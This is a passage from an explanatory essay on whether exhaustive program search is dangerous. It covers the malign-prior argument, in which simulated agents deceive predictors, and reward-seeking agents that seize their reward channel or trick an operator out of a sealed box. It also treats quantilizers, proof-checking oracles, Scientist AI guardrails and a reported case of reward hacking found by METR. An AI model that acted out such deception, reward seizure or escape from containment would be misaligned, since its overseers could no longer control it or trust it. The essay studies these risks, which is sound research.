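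The agents' program needs A bits for their world, for the output, and for the chance that they try to influence predictions and succeed in controlling that output. They also have to pick this camera's data from everything they might reproduce. If they divide their efforts equally among N sets of data, only one in N of their attempts matches this camera, which costs n = log₂ N bits. The agents' program has more weight than the intended one if

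A + n < D

Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bits are needed to specify the world. The shortest version of its rules that he found takes 6 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern of 8 × 8 cells and 2 for reading the output, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Christiano also converts unlikely choices into bits, so 10 bits are added if one civilisation in a thousand would try to steer the result. Adding another 10 for the chance that they control the output makes A 148 bits. The first row of the table uses these numbers, with a trillion sets of data, and each later row changes one assumption.

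| Assumption | Agents' program | Intended program | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion sets of data (n = 40) | 188 bits | 1,000 bits | The agents', by a factor of 2^812 |
| The world and its output take 1,000 bytes | 8,060 bits | 1,000 bits | The intended one, by 2^7,060 |
| One civilisation in 10^300 tries | 1,175 bits | 1,000 bits | The intended one, by 2^175 |
| Being selective saves only 40 bits (n = 960) | 1,108 bits | 1,000 bits | The intended one, by 2^108 |
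| The intended program takes 150 bits | 188 bits | 150 bits | The intended one, by 2^38 |

The fourth row concerns the main point of dispute. If the agents gave every set of data the weight it has in the universal prior, n would equal D, and their program would always be A bits too long. They can win only if they save more than A bits by ignoring data that don't matter to them. Xu gives estimates for two ways to do this. The agents can concentrate on people whose programming language gives the agents' own world a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. They can also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these save at most 40 bits, which isn't enough in this example.

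Other savings could be much larger. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that the definition of the universal prior doesn't require the predictor to be a computer inside the world it predicts. The data could come from inside a star or from a dust cloud, so the intended program needs bits to specify a sensor on an inhabited planet. The agents only care about decision makers, so their program can leave out most of this information. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify an important decision made with a particular version of the prior. The intended program would then be far longer than 1,000 bits, and even a world of 1,000 bytes could easily beat it.

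This all depends on guesses about physics. Nobody has shown that an 8 × 8 pattern in the Game of Life can lead to intelligent life. Xu, who says he isn't an expert, mentions a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever, and one of 12 cells that copies itself under slightly different rules. These patterns are far simpler than agents who study physics. Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably produce worlds hospitable to life, but this is also a guess.

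Another version of the comparison avoids most of these guesses by giving both worlds the same laws. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines a civilisation elsewhere building a trillion copies of our planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. The program for each copy consists of the shared laws, the other universe's starting state, and directions for finding the copy. If the starting state and directions take as many bits as they do for the original planet, the copies together have a trillion times its weight. But if finding a copy takes 50 more bits, the original has about 1,100 times the weight of all the copies together.

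### Doing the selection without the agents

The AI researcher Michael Cohen replied to Christiano that a short program could make the agents' selection directly. It would look through possible worlds for data that matter to decision makers and reproduce those data, without any agents who might later alter them. He gave rough estimates in bits, leaving out costs that the two programs share:

| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
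|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** | **47–277** |
| **Direct selection without agents** | **30** | **18–100** |

On Cohen's best guesses, the direct program has 2^66 times the weight of the agents' program. But the ranges overlap, so the agents' program could also have more weight, and Christiano thought it would. He argued that an important decision is complicated for a program to recognise, while agents who wanted a program to find their message could make it conspicuous. A program that looks for conspicuous messages should therefore be shorter than one that looks for important decisions. Cohen accepted that this would save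 some bits and lowered his guess for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which still gave the direct program 2^51 times the weight. The two didn't reach agreement, and neither had a way to measure the lengths.

### What a time cap changes

Simulated agents, unlike learned planners, could steer the result even when the task doesn't reward planning. In a search for a program that labels photographs of dogs, for example, agents who can predict our world can also predict which label a person will give to a photograph. They would have no advantage in a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe, because a short program containing the rules can work out every answer.

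The agents do need a very generous time cap, because life has to evolve in their world and then they have to predict events in ours. Clark cited a figure of 10^38 instructions for simulating every brain before humanity. A cap far below that would exclude any world in which evolution takes as much computation as it did on Earth. Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations for the universe so far gives a rough idea of what the intended program would need.

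With Y at 10^12, neither program finishes, and the search has to return something faster. It could still return a learned planner. With Y at 10^150, both may finish, and the comparison in bits applies. A cap of 10^100 could be worse than either. It would exclude an exact simulation of our universe, but might leave enough time for a smaller world whose agents predict ours by approximation. The cap would then have removed the agents' main competitor. (The search would run all the worlds that fit within its caps, whatever the moral status of their inhabitants.)

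One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed averaging over all programs of limited length and running time, noting that this would still bound the error relative to any good predictor within those limits. Another replied that such limits usually exclude our universe as a candidate. The remaining programs would be efficient predictors rather than descriptions of reality, and the bound doesn't rule out that they have goals of their own.

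As with the maze planner, a penalty on running time is much weaker than a cap. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the intended program of 1,000 bits takes 10^120 steps and the agents' program of 188 bits takes 10^150. Kt is then about 1,399 for the intended program and 686 for the agents'. The speed prior, which counts length twice, gives 2,399 and 874. Even a program of 10,000 bits that needs only a billion steps would lose to the agents' program, because its Kt would be about 10,030. Xu suggests that the speed prior might make simulated agents less influential, but in this example their program still has the lower score.

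### Whether the agents can control the output

Cohen also doubted that the agents could know what their program outputs. In the usual setup, the program writes its output on a tape that nothing in the simulated world can read, so no experiment can show the agents which events produce a 0 or a 1. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally long program that writes a 0. He argued that agents who understood this would have little reason to spend resources on a guess.

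Christiano replied that swapping 0 and 1 halves the intended program's weight too, so the comparison doesn't change. The agents also don't have to be certain, because they could put the same message in many places at once, such as a region near the starting pattern, the most energetic events in their universe, or huge structures that are easy to detect. A program that reads the message the wrong way gets the earlier data wrong and is ruled out, so a failed guess doesn't push the prediction in the opposite direction. The agents would also design their signals to be easy for a short program to find, whereas a camera on Earth isn't designed for that.

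Timing is another difficulty, because a program that reads one cell in the Game of Life from the first step will have written a great deal before any agents exist. Xu answers that the program can start reading later, which takes few bits if the starting time has a short description, as 10^100 does. The intended program has a similar problem, since it must start when the camera does. Wyeth still considers timing an obstacle, because specifying a suitable late moment may take too many bits.

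The agents might also be unable to change the chosen cell at every step. They could compute their predictions first and broadcast them later at high speed, but their physics may limit this too. Xu expects them to use the simplest output they can control, even if simpler ones exist.

### Whether the agents can know who is using it

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a problem about the agents' computing power in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, so agents inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. Those people would probably prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow.

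In an exhaustive search with caps, the agents have too little computation to simulate the search. Their program gets at most Y steps per training example, while the whole search takes about Y × 2^X. They couldn't even keep up with the part of the search that runs their own world, because a simulation of that part would contain the agents running the same simulation, and so on, with each level slower than the one above. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the user reads their output, the real moment would already have passed.

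A commenter replied that the agents could reason about the search without running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will earn its trust without testing them on a second government with ten more experts. nostalgebraist was not convinced, because a small error in an approximation can have a large effect. For example, a very thin layer of the air flowing past a wing behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that ignores this layer gets the forces on the wing wrong. A system that contains a model of itself might be just as sensitive to small errors.

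So the agents can't calculate exactly what the user's search will do, and nobody has shown whether rough reasoning would be enough to steer the result. The point about fast programs is weaker for the magic laptop, because its owner can run slow ones. But the agents would have to guess that someone with so much computing power exists, since they could never simulate the owner's search.

### Costs and rival agents

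Simulating other worlds takes resources that the agents could use for things they value. Xu replies that the resources needed are mostly fixed and that there are many worlds to influence. Christiano adds that a civilisation could decide at random whether to try. If it tries with a probability of 1 percent, its expected use of resources falls by a factor of 100, while its program loses less than 7 bits of weight.

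Cohen objected that this reduces what the agents can expect to gain as much as what they give up. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the agents' program has 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, and so determines 99.9 percent of the prediction. If the agents act with a probability of one half, the ratio falls to 500 and their share is still 99.8 percent. With a probability of 1 percent, the ratio is 10 and the share is 91 percent. The agents largely lose this advantage when the two programs start with similar weights.

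Agents in different worlds might want opposite things and cancel each other out. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because every extra bit halves a program's weight, so one simple world may dominate any given decision. If 100 worlds had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 percent, so they would seldom interfere with each other. But civilisations that can't communicate would all have to settle on this arrangement, and Wyeth suspects they would find it hard to reason about each other.

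Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. He still lists many conditions that must hold for it to work. The agents' world must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care strongly about other universes. The predicted world must also be computable, and preferably simple. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. His April 2025 post is the most recent of the ten listed on LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* index page, which was last edited in February 2026.

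### The same argument without short programs

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction (*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, 2024). In his story, people in a conflict with an alien civilisation consult a superintelligent oracle that always answers honestly. They ask whether their president will approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they instead give in to the aliens' demands.

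By ordinary calculation, war is more likely to satisfy the president. But simulating an oracle at this moment takes little computing power, so there could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. The oracle also estimates that most civilisations that might run such simulations have values closer to the aliens'. To influence real oracles, these civilisations would make the simulated president disapprove whenever a simulated oracle recommends war. The oracle concludes that it is probably in such a simulation, and honestly predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

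Matolcsi sees two mistakes in this arrangement. The first is overlooking that the oracle and the people can have good reasons to disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A simulation that uses little compute may contain only the oracle, so a farmer near the border who knows that he exists has evidence against being in a simulation. The larger mistake, he thinks, is asking for probabilities without considering how much is at stake in each case. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, and each matters a billionth as much as the real one. The oracle is then almost certainly in a simulation, but the real decision accounts for 99.9 percent of what is at stake.

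In Matolcsi's version the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while in Xu's they might run just one, in a place that a short program can find. Matolcsi regards the arguments as otherwise the same, but they apply to exhaustive search differently. The search only runs and scores programs, without reasoning about simulations, so Xu's version applies to it directly if a program that simulates such a world fits within the caps. Matolcsi's version applies when the winning program is itself a very capable reasoner, which can happen even if the time cap is too small to simulate a universe.

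A review posted under Xu's article also argues that the problem would affect not only Solomonoff induction but any predictor that prefers simple explanations, judges them by its own observations and can reason well enough about other possible worlds. One person replied that he couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any argument of this kind. Matolcsi himself says the problem probably doesn't matter in the near future, because an honest oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

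### How much damage the theorems allow

Sterkenburg's proof of the regret bound for Solomonoff's average doesn't depend on why a program gives wrong answers, so the bound also covers deliberate deception. Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long and never makes a mistake. The average's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits, and each time it puts 99.9 percent confidence on a wrong answer, it loses about 10 bits. All the simulated agents together could therefore cause at most about 100 such errors. But the agents might need only one error at an important moment.

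A search that keeps only one program has a weaker guarantee. After a false prediction, its user can add the correct answer to the data and search again, which removes the program responsible. The next program selected could simulate another world whose agents have waited for a later decision. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) studies an agent that relies on its single most probable model of the world. They prove that the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour approach the truth if the true environment has any weight in the prior. The theorem doesn't give a bound on the number of errors the agent makes first.

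These guarantees also require the user to find out the right answer. In Matolcsi's story, people who give in to the aliens never learn what would have happened in a war, so a false prediction about the war would never count against the program that made it. For the same reason, Leike and Hutter's contrived priors can make AIXI behave badly forever. But nobody has proved that simulated agents have enough weight in any ordinary programming language to produce the same effect.

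## Which searches are dangerous, and how a search can be restricted

The owner of the magic laptop can run some enormous searches without risk. Playing every tic-tac-toe strategy for X against every strategy for O takes about 10^2,345 games, far more computation than the universe could have done so far, but it only produces a program that plays tic-tac-toe. So we can't answer the question from 2020, "At what point would you get worried about AI safety?", with an amount of computation alone. The danger depends mainly on what a program has to model to get the best score, and on what people do with its output. More computation matters because it lets the search reach programs that model more.

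### Five tasks for the same machine

The best tic-tac-toe program only has to model the rules, and perhaps the habits of weak opponents if it is scored against them. There are 2,423 unfinished positions in which it is X's turn. The owner can run the winning program on all of them, write down its moves and delete the program. Only a table of moves remains, whatever went on inside the program, and an ordinary computer can check every entry.

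For MNIST, the best program has to model how people write digits. It outputs one of ten labels, so its mistakes can do no more damage than a misread digit. A time cap of a billion steps per image is more than enough for a good recogniser. Simulated agents could compete with it only if Y were enormous. The laptop could list the winning program's answers to all 2^6,272 possible images of this size, but nobody could check the list.

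In chess or Go, the program that wins the search is probably a planner, but the rules fix the consequences of every move and the goal concerns only the board. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions and Go about 2 × 10^170. If the time cap Y is well above these numbers, a short program containing the rules and the backward procedure plays perfectly. If Y is lower, the best program has to rely on rules of thumb that nobody gave it and that may be hard to understand. A higher time cap can therefore make this search easier to trust, whereas for MNIST it adds a risk. This assumes that the scorer uses the true value of each position. If it uses results against other programs, the winning program may crash its opponents, as the evolved five-in-a-row player did.

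Internet text is harder, because the best predictor has to model the people who wrote it, the events they wrote about and their plans. This makes a learned planner more likely, and simulated agents would have good reason to influence a predictor that people use for important decisions. A program can't improve its score by changing the world if the scorer uses only old text, but it may be able to if the scorer uses text that people write after reading the predictions. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy doesn't determine which one the program gives. The user could ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, but that forecast may be wrong as soon as someone acts on it.

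How a text predictor is used also matters a great deal. Bad predictions waste a little storage space when someone uses it to compress files, but its output affects the world when someone asks it to complete a plan and then carries out the plan.

A program that acts in the world for reward can be dangerous without a hidden goal or any simulated agents. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* builds such a program from two searches. The first finds a program that predicts the data from many sensors, including the reward channel, and the second finds a policy that earns a high reward according to those predictions. The best policy may be to take control of the reward channel and stop people from interfering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that this is the optimal way to maximise reward wherever it is feasible.

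The following table is an original analysis, not a published result.

| Task | What the best program has to model | Main failures | Effect of higher X and Y | When to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | The rules | A scorer that rewards beating weak players | Almost none | Never |
| MNIST digits | Handwriting and how people label it | Memorised answers; simulated agents if Y is enormous | Worse once Y allows whole worlds | When something important depends on the labels |
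| Chess or Go | The rules and future positions | Exploiting opponents or their computers | Better once Y allows exact solution | When the program can affect anything besides the board |
| Internet text | People, their plans and the world | Learned planners; simulated agents; self-fulfilling forecasts | Worse, as the program models more | When people act on the predictions |
| Acting for reward | Everything that can change the reward | Seizing the reward channel, in addition to all of the above | Worse, as the policy becomes more capable | Before anyone runs the winner outside a test |

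The boundaries between these tasks aren't sharp. For example, a chess program that plays strangers online for money also acts in the world for reward.

### Other places to draw the line

In *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, one participant was terrified of trying to create superhuman AI but had no objection to beating humans at a narrow task like protein folding. Before any attempt at general AI, this person would want several months of discussion and the unanimous approval of the world's leading AI ethics experts.

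Another forum commenter separates safe searches from dangerous ones by the size of the candidates. The commenter proposes using unlimited computing power to simulate atoms with full quantum accuracy and trying every arrangement to find the smallest one that works as an OR gate, a basic part of a computer. A search over large arrangements could find one that contains a computer running an AI, but the commenter thinks that arrangements of 100 atoms should be fine and would still allow a lot of interesting chemistry.

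This search is safe because 100 atoms can't carry out a long computation, however they are arranged, not because there are few candidates. If each atom can be any of 90 elements at any of a billion points, there are about 10^937 arrangements. That is more than the number of 3,000-bit programs, and a program of that length might simulate a world.

The commenter's other reason is that the simulation contains only a molecule in a vacuum or in a simple mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, with no people. A drug that made people care less about AI risk would therefore not score higher for doing so. If the simulation included the laboratory and its staff, such a drug might win. The test measures only how well a molecule works as a gate, so people who make the winning molecule still have to find out whether it is poisonous.

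Nobody has calculated the size at which arrangements of atoms become dangerous, and 100 atoms is a cautious guess. What the search can change matters more than the number of atoms. For example, a protein of 100 amino acids has around 1,500 atoms, but searching for its folded shape looks safe too, because the user fixes the sequence and the search varies only the shape.

### Harm from running the candidates

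A search might also do harm before anyone uses the winner. A 2012 LessWrong post introduced the term "computation hazard" for a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. Its main example is a program that predicts people by simulating them so accurately that the simulated people are conscious. They might suffer, and the program would delete them once it had its prediction. An exhaustive search would run every such program that fits within its caps, once for every training example.

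Limiting what the winning program can do doesn't help these minds, so the search would have to recognise them beforehand. The post discusses a test called a nonperson predicate, which clears a program only if it is certainly not a person. A program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100 would pass easily. For more complicated programs, the test might have to run part of the program or build a model of a person for comparison, which could itself create a person.

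One commenter objected that the search would need too much computation to be a worry. The commenter said no conceivable computer could perform 10^10,000 operations and doubted that turning the whole galaxy into a computer would allow even 10^1,000. The commenter added that a brute-force search would never get past Turing machines with five or six states, because some of them run for so long. The post's writer agreed that running most algorithms is unrealistic and said the category was mainly of philosophical interest.

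The argument about Turing machines fails if the search has a time limit. There are about 3 × 10^20 seven-state machines, so running each for a million steps takes 3 × 10^26 steps, comparable to the largest training runs of 2025. The argument about operations depends on how short a program with a mind in it can be. Suppose Xu's guess of 128 bits for a world in the Game of Life is right, and that minds appear within 10^38 steps, Clark's figure for simulating every brain before humanity. Running all programs of up to 128 bits for that long takes about 7 × 10^76 steps, which a computer with the mass of the sun could in principle do in a minute. If a world needs 10^120 steps instead, the total is about 10^159, more than the universe could have done. Both the program length and the number of steps are guesses, so the objection is strong for existing computers, inconclusive for much larger ones,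 and doesn't apply to the magic laptop.

The same commenter also pointed out that the programs most likely to contain minds are short ones that run for a very long time, which practical searches avoid anyway. So the simplest precaution for the laptop's owner is a low limit on how long each program can run.

Participants also disagreed about whether simulating a suffering person adds suffering to the world. One compared a simulation to a window onto a person who exists elsewhere whether or not we run the simulation. Another thought that creating happy people, even briefly, would be good. More computing won't settle either question.

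### Letting out only what a proof checker accepts

Several proposals restrict what reaches the user of a search without making the search less powerful. The strictest applies to an oracle, which in AI safety usually means a very intelligent system that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish this sense from the everyday one, which is software that people query for specialised tasks.

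*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes the restriction in three steps:

1. The user states a mathematical theorem in a formal language and asks the AI to prove it.
2. The AI's output goes only to a proof checker.
3. The checker reports whether the proof is correct, which takes one bit, and discards the proof.

If the checker works, a "yes" is correct whatever the AI's goals are, and the user never reads anything the AI wrote. The method works for every problem in NP, since proposed solutions are quick to check.

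The absence of a "yes" means much less, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or may have withheld one. An AI that answers 1,000 questions can choose which true theorems to confirm, so it still has some influence over the user. For example, if the user asks for a program one bit at a time and many programs meet the specification, the AI could withhold some proofs to steer the user towards the program it prefers.

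The magic laptop removes this weakness because it needs no AI, which could withhold a proof. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that checking a proof and finding one are separate jobs, and that interactive theorem provers can do the checking. With unlimited computing, the laptop can find a proof by trying every string up to some length in a fixed order. If none passes the check, the theorem has no proof within that length.

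Some true statements have no proof of any length. If set theory is consistent, one such statement is that the 748-state Turing machine never stops. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a similar program that runs forever if a stronger theory is consistent.

A more practical limit is that people can't state most of their questions formally. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* collects possible uses, and one critic replied that even formalising some of them would require a strongly superhuman intelligence. The list's writer estimated that only two or three were practical with the systems people will build before the singularity. Of the five tasks in the table, proof checking suits only tic-tac-toe and chess or Go.

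### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how strongly the search optimises the score, because the score may be wrong. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

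No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected cost rises by at most the same factor. This holds for any cost, including one nobody has thought of. In the examples in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of a million plans. The plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the ten highest-scoring plans exploit a flaw in the scorer, and each causes damage worth 100,000 points.

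| Plans the quantilizer picks from | Average score | Chance of a damaging plan | Average score minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 0.001% | 49 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 0.01% | 85 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 99.95 | 1% | −900 |
| Only the best one | 100 | 100% | −99,900 |

The best q here is about 14 percent, which gives an average of almost 86 after the damage. Someone who doesn't know about the flaw can't calculate the best q, but could still choose a moderate one, because going from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent adds only 4.5 points to the average score.

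*When to use quantilization* examines which hidden effects the method can handle. If these effects can be very bad but not very good, and the base distribution's expected hidden loss is at most k, quantilization guarantees a result of at least the expected score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the possible harm is limited, taking the highest-scoring action may be better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee. A person's ordinary actions might have huge benefits that offset huge costs, and a quantilizer could keep the costs while losing the benefits.

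Repeated decisions weaken the limit. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and a person would be equally likely to do either. With q = 1/2, each choice can become at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of a million choices can become 2^1,000,000 times as likely. If another computer recorded the trades as zeros and ones and ran them as a program, the AI could stay within the limit every minute and still write the code of a hostile AI. An AI that quantilized each trade separately would have no reason to do this, but the limit on single decisions doesn't rule it out. Applying q to the whole sequence limits the total risk, but reduces the gain from each decision.

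For exhaustive search, the hardest part is finding a base distribution. In a uniform distribution over all 1,000-bit programs, nearly every program is useless. If only one program in 2^900 does the task, q has to be about 2^(−900), and the cost limit of 2^900 times the base cost is too high to be useful.

One critic argues that quantilizing is then much the same as lowering the length cap. The best n-bit program has a share of roughly 2^(−n) in a distribution that favours short programs, so a quantilizer with q a little below this does at least as well. Conversely, a short program can generate a long list of random candidates, and about n bits are enough to specify one in the top 2^(−n). The critic concludes that quantilizers are a failure. However, the second step assumes that a short program can sample from the base distribution. Nobody knows a short program that samples from the actions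 people would take, so the argument is much weaker against a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour.

### Keeping the agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that chooses actions for reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI is designed to maximize only the current episode's reward, and power gained outside the room would come too late to increase it.

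That reasoning works only if BoMAI's model of the world is right. BoMAI might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number a memory cell holds later. This model predicts the past as well as the correct one does, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI believed it, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that changes the cell.

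To avoid such models, Cohen and colleagues penalise models for using memory. Each model has a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, for its calculations during an episode, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, needing 100 extra cells divides a model's weight by 10^200. The true model doesn't have to simulate outside events until the door opens, while a model in which those events affect the current reward has to keep track of them during the episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one, and prove from this that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

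In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. These episodes become rarer, and BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among programs with above-median scores on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The safety theorem concerns the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

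Even with a model that is harmless in Cohen and colleagues' sense, BoMAI still has an incentive to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. They don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover a bad answer and try again, perhaps after asking BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This works for a faulty proof, but less well if the operator leaves with instructions for a new virus or a financial system, where the first mistake could do serious damage.

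### Aligning a perfect optimiser

Christiano's magic box lets us study this problem without the details of real machine learning. The box finds the highest-scoring string of n bits using only n times the computation needed to score one string, whereas brute force has to score all 2^n strings.

The challenge is to use the box to build an AI that is about as capable as the reward-seeking agent but leaves people in control. Christiano hopes to find a policy that answers questions using everything the dangerous agent knows, including how to gain influence, so that people can ask it what to do. He has no proof that this is possible, and he would also welcome a clear argument that it is impossible, because that argument would show what a solution for real systems has to do differently.

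One commenter pointed out that the box can find a bad input for a finished program, but can't directly search for a program that behaves well on every input. That would require using the box inside the test that the box is optimising.

The magic laptop doesn't have this limit. For every 1,000-bit program, its owner could try all 2^6,272 possible MNIST-sized images and reject the program if it behaved badly on any of them. This takes about 10^2,189 runs, a finite number. So with unlimited computing the owner can check every case for hidden bad behaviour, but only if they have a program that recognises it. Christiano hopes to get that program from the box as well.

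He also considers replacing the box with brute force. The reward-seeking agent would then be extremely slow, so a safe competitor could be slow too. If people can't match even this agent, he would be relatively pessimistic about making machine learning safe.

### Predicting without acting

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the system averages over many theories, but neural networks would approximate the average so that it could run on real computers.

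One use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is above a limit people have set. Suppose two theories fit the data. One has 90 percent of the weight and gives a 0.1 percent chance of harm, while the other has 10 percent of the weight and gives a 30 percent chance. The weighted average is 3.1 percent, so a limit of 1 percent blocks the action. A search that kept only the more probable theory would have allowed the action.

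Bengio and colleagues want to keep the predictor from becoming an agent by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. They also suggest asking it only counterfactual questions, about what would happen in a situation that its answer can't influence. This would address self-fulfilling forecasts, though the answers may leave out consequences that people need to know about.

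Their paper is a research plan without equations, so it contains reasons to expect safety but no theorem about a finished system. They expect the prior over theories to favour honest ones without hidden agendas. The malign prior argument is a reason to doubt this for very high time caps. At the time caps of real computers, the more immediate problems are approximation errors and the definition of harm. People could also turn the predictor back into an agent by asking which of a million actions would most probably raise some score, and then taking that action.

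## From unlimited computing to real compute thresholds

European and Californian law now place extra duties on developers who train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing, in effect using that amount to decide when to worry. None of these thresholds comes from the theory of exhaustive search, and researchers disagree about whether that theory is relevant to real systems.

### Whether the unlimited case is relevant

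Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends the study of programs that would need impossibly large computers. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But Poe also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows from the one before, whereas nothing determines the next move in chess.

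In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by following every possible line of moves to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. But someone who still shared Poe's confusion could not have started on a practical program. Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't say how to do a task with unlimited computing, we don't yet understand the task. He adds that exact definitions make criticism possible. For example, when someone points out that AIXI would harm people to secure its reward, its defenders can't reply that they meant something else.

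MIRI used the same reasoning in 2015 to choose its research problems. It looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if they were much simpler, such as how to give a computer the goal of making diamonds. Brute force can find programs that predict what the computer's sensors will record, but those programs need not contain anything labelled "carbon atom". The computer might also replace a model made of atoms with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its goal would still have to apply to the new model.

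Critics replied that plentiful computing can hide the hard part of a problem. One gave the example of computer graphics, where a good simulation computes only the parts of a scene that affect the result, so its running time may not depend on the size of the simulated world. Someone who starts from unlimited computing has no reason to look for such a method. Practical graphics systems also combine many special approximations, which are too complicated for proofs, so people test them by experiment.

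MIRI's side replied by citing the expert systems of the 1970s, which used hand-written rules. Their builders could also have said that only complicated rules of thumb would work, until Judea Pearl and others developed an exact theory of reasoning with probabilities. The critic objected that this theory replaced expert systems in only a few fields. Expert systems survived for decades in robotics, vision and speech recognition, until neural networks began to displace them.

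AI has since developed largely as the critic expected. Nobody built today's language models by starting from AIXI and reducing the computing it needs. But the theory was right that a strong search finds flaws in its scorer, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed in 2026. The theory can't be used to calculate how much computing makes a search dangerous. The computing that trains a leading language model by gradient descent would be enough to search exhaustively only through programs of up to about 11 bytes, so any estimate of a dangerous amount has to assume a particular search method.

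### Estimates from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a draft report estimating how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and considered how much computing went into "training" it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises her six estimates, which she called biological anchors. All six are based on the algorithms of 2020.

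| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
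| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

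The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total of 10^41 operations works out to around 3,000 per second for each animal, which is plausible for a worm with a few hundred neurons. The total leaves out the bodies and surroundings in which those neurons evolved, and simulating them could take many orders of magnitude more computation.

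Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of how much computing developers could afford. The combination gave about an 8 percent probability of transformative AI before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050. Cotra chose 2050 as the median.

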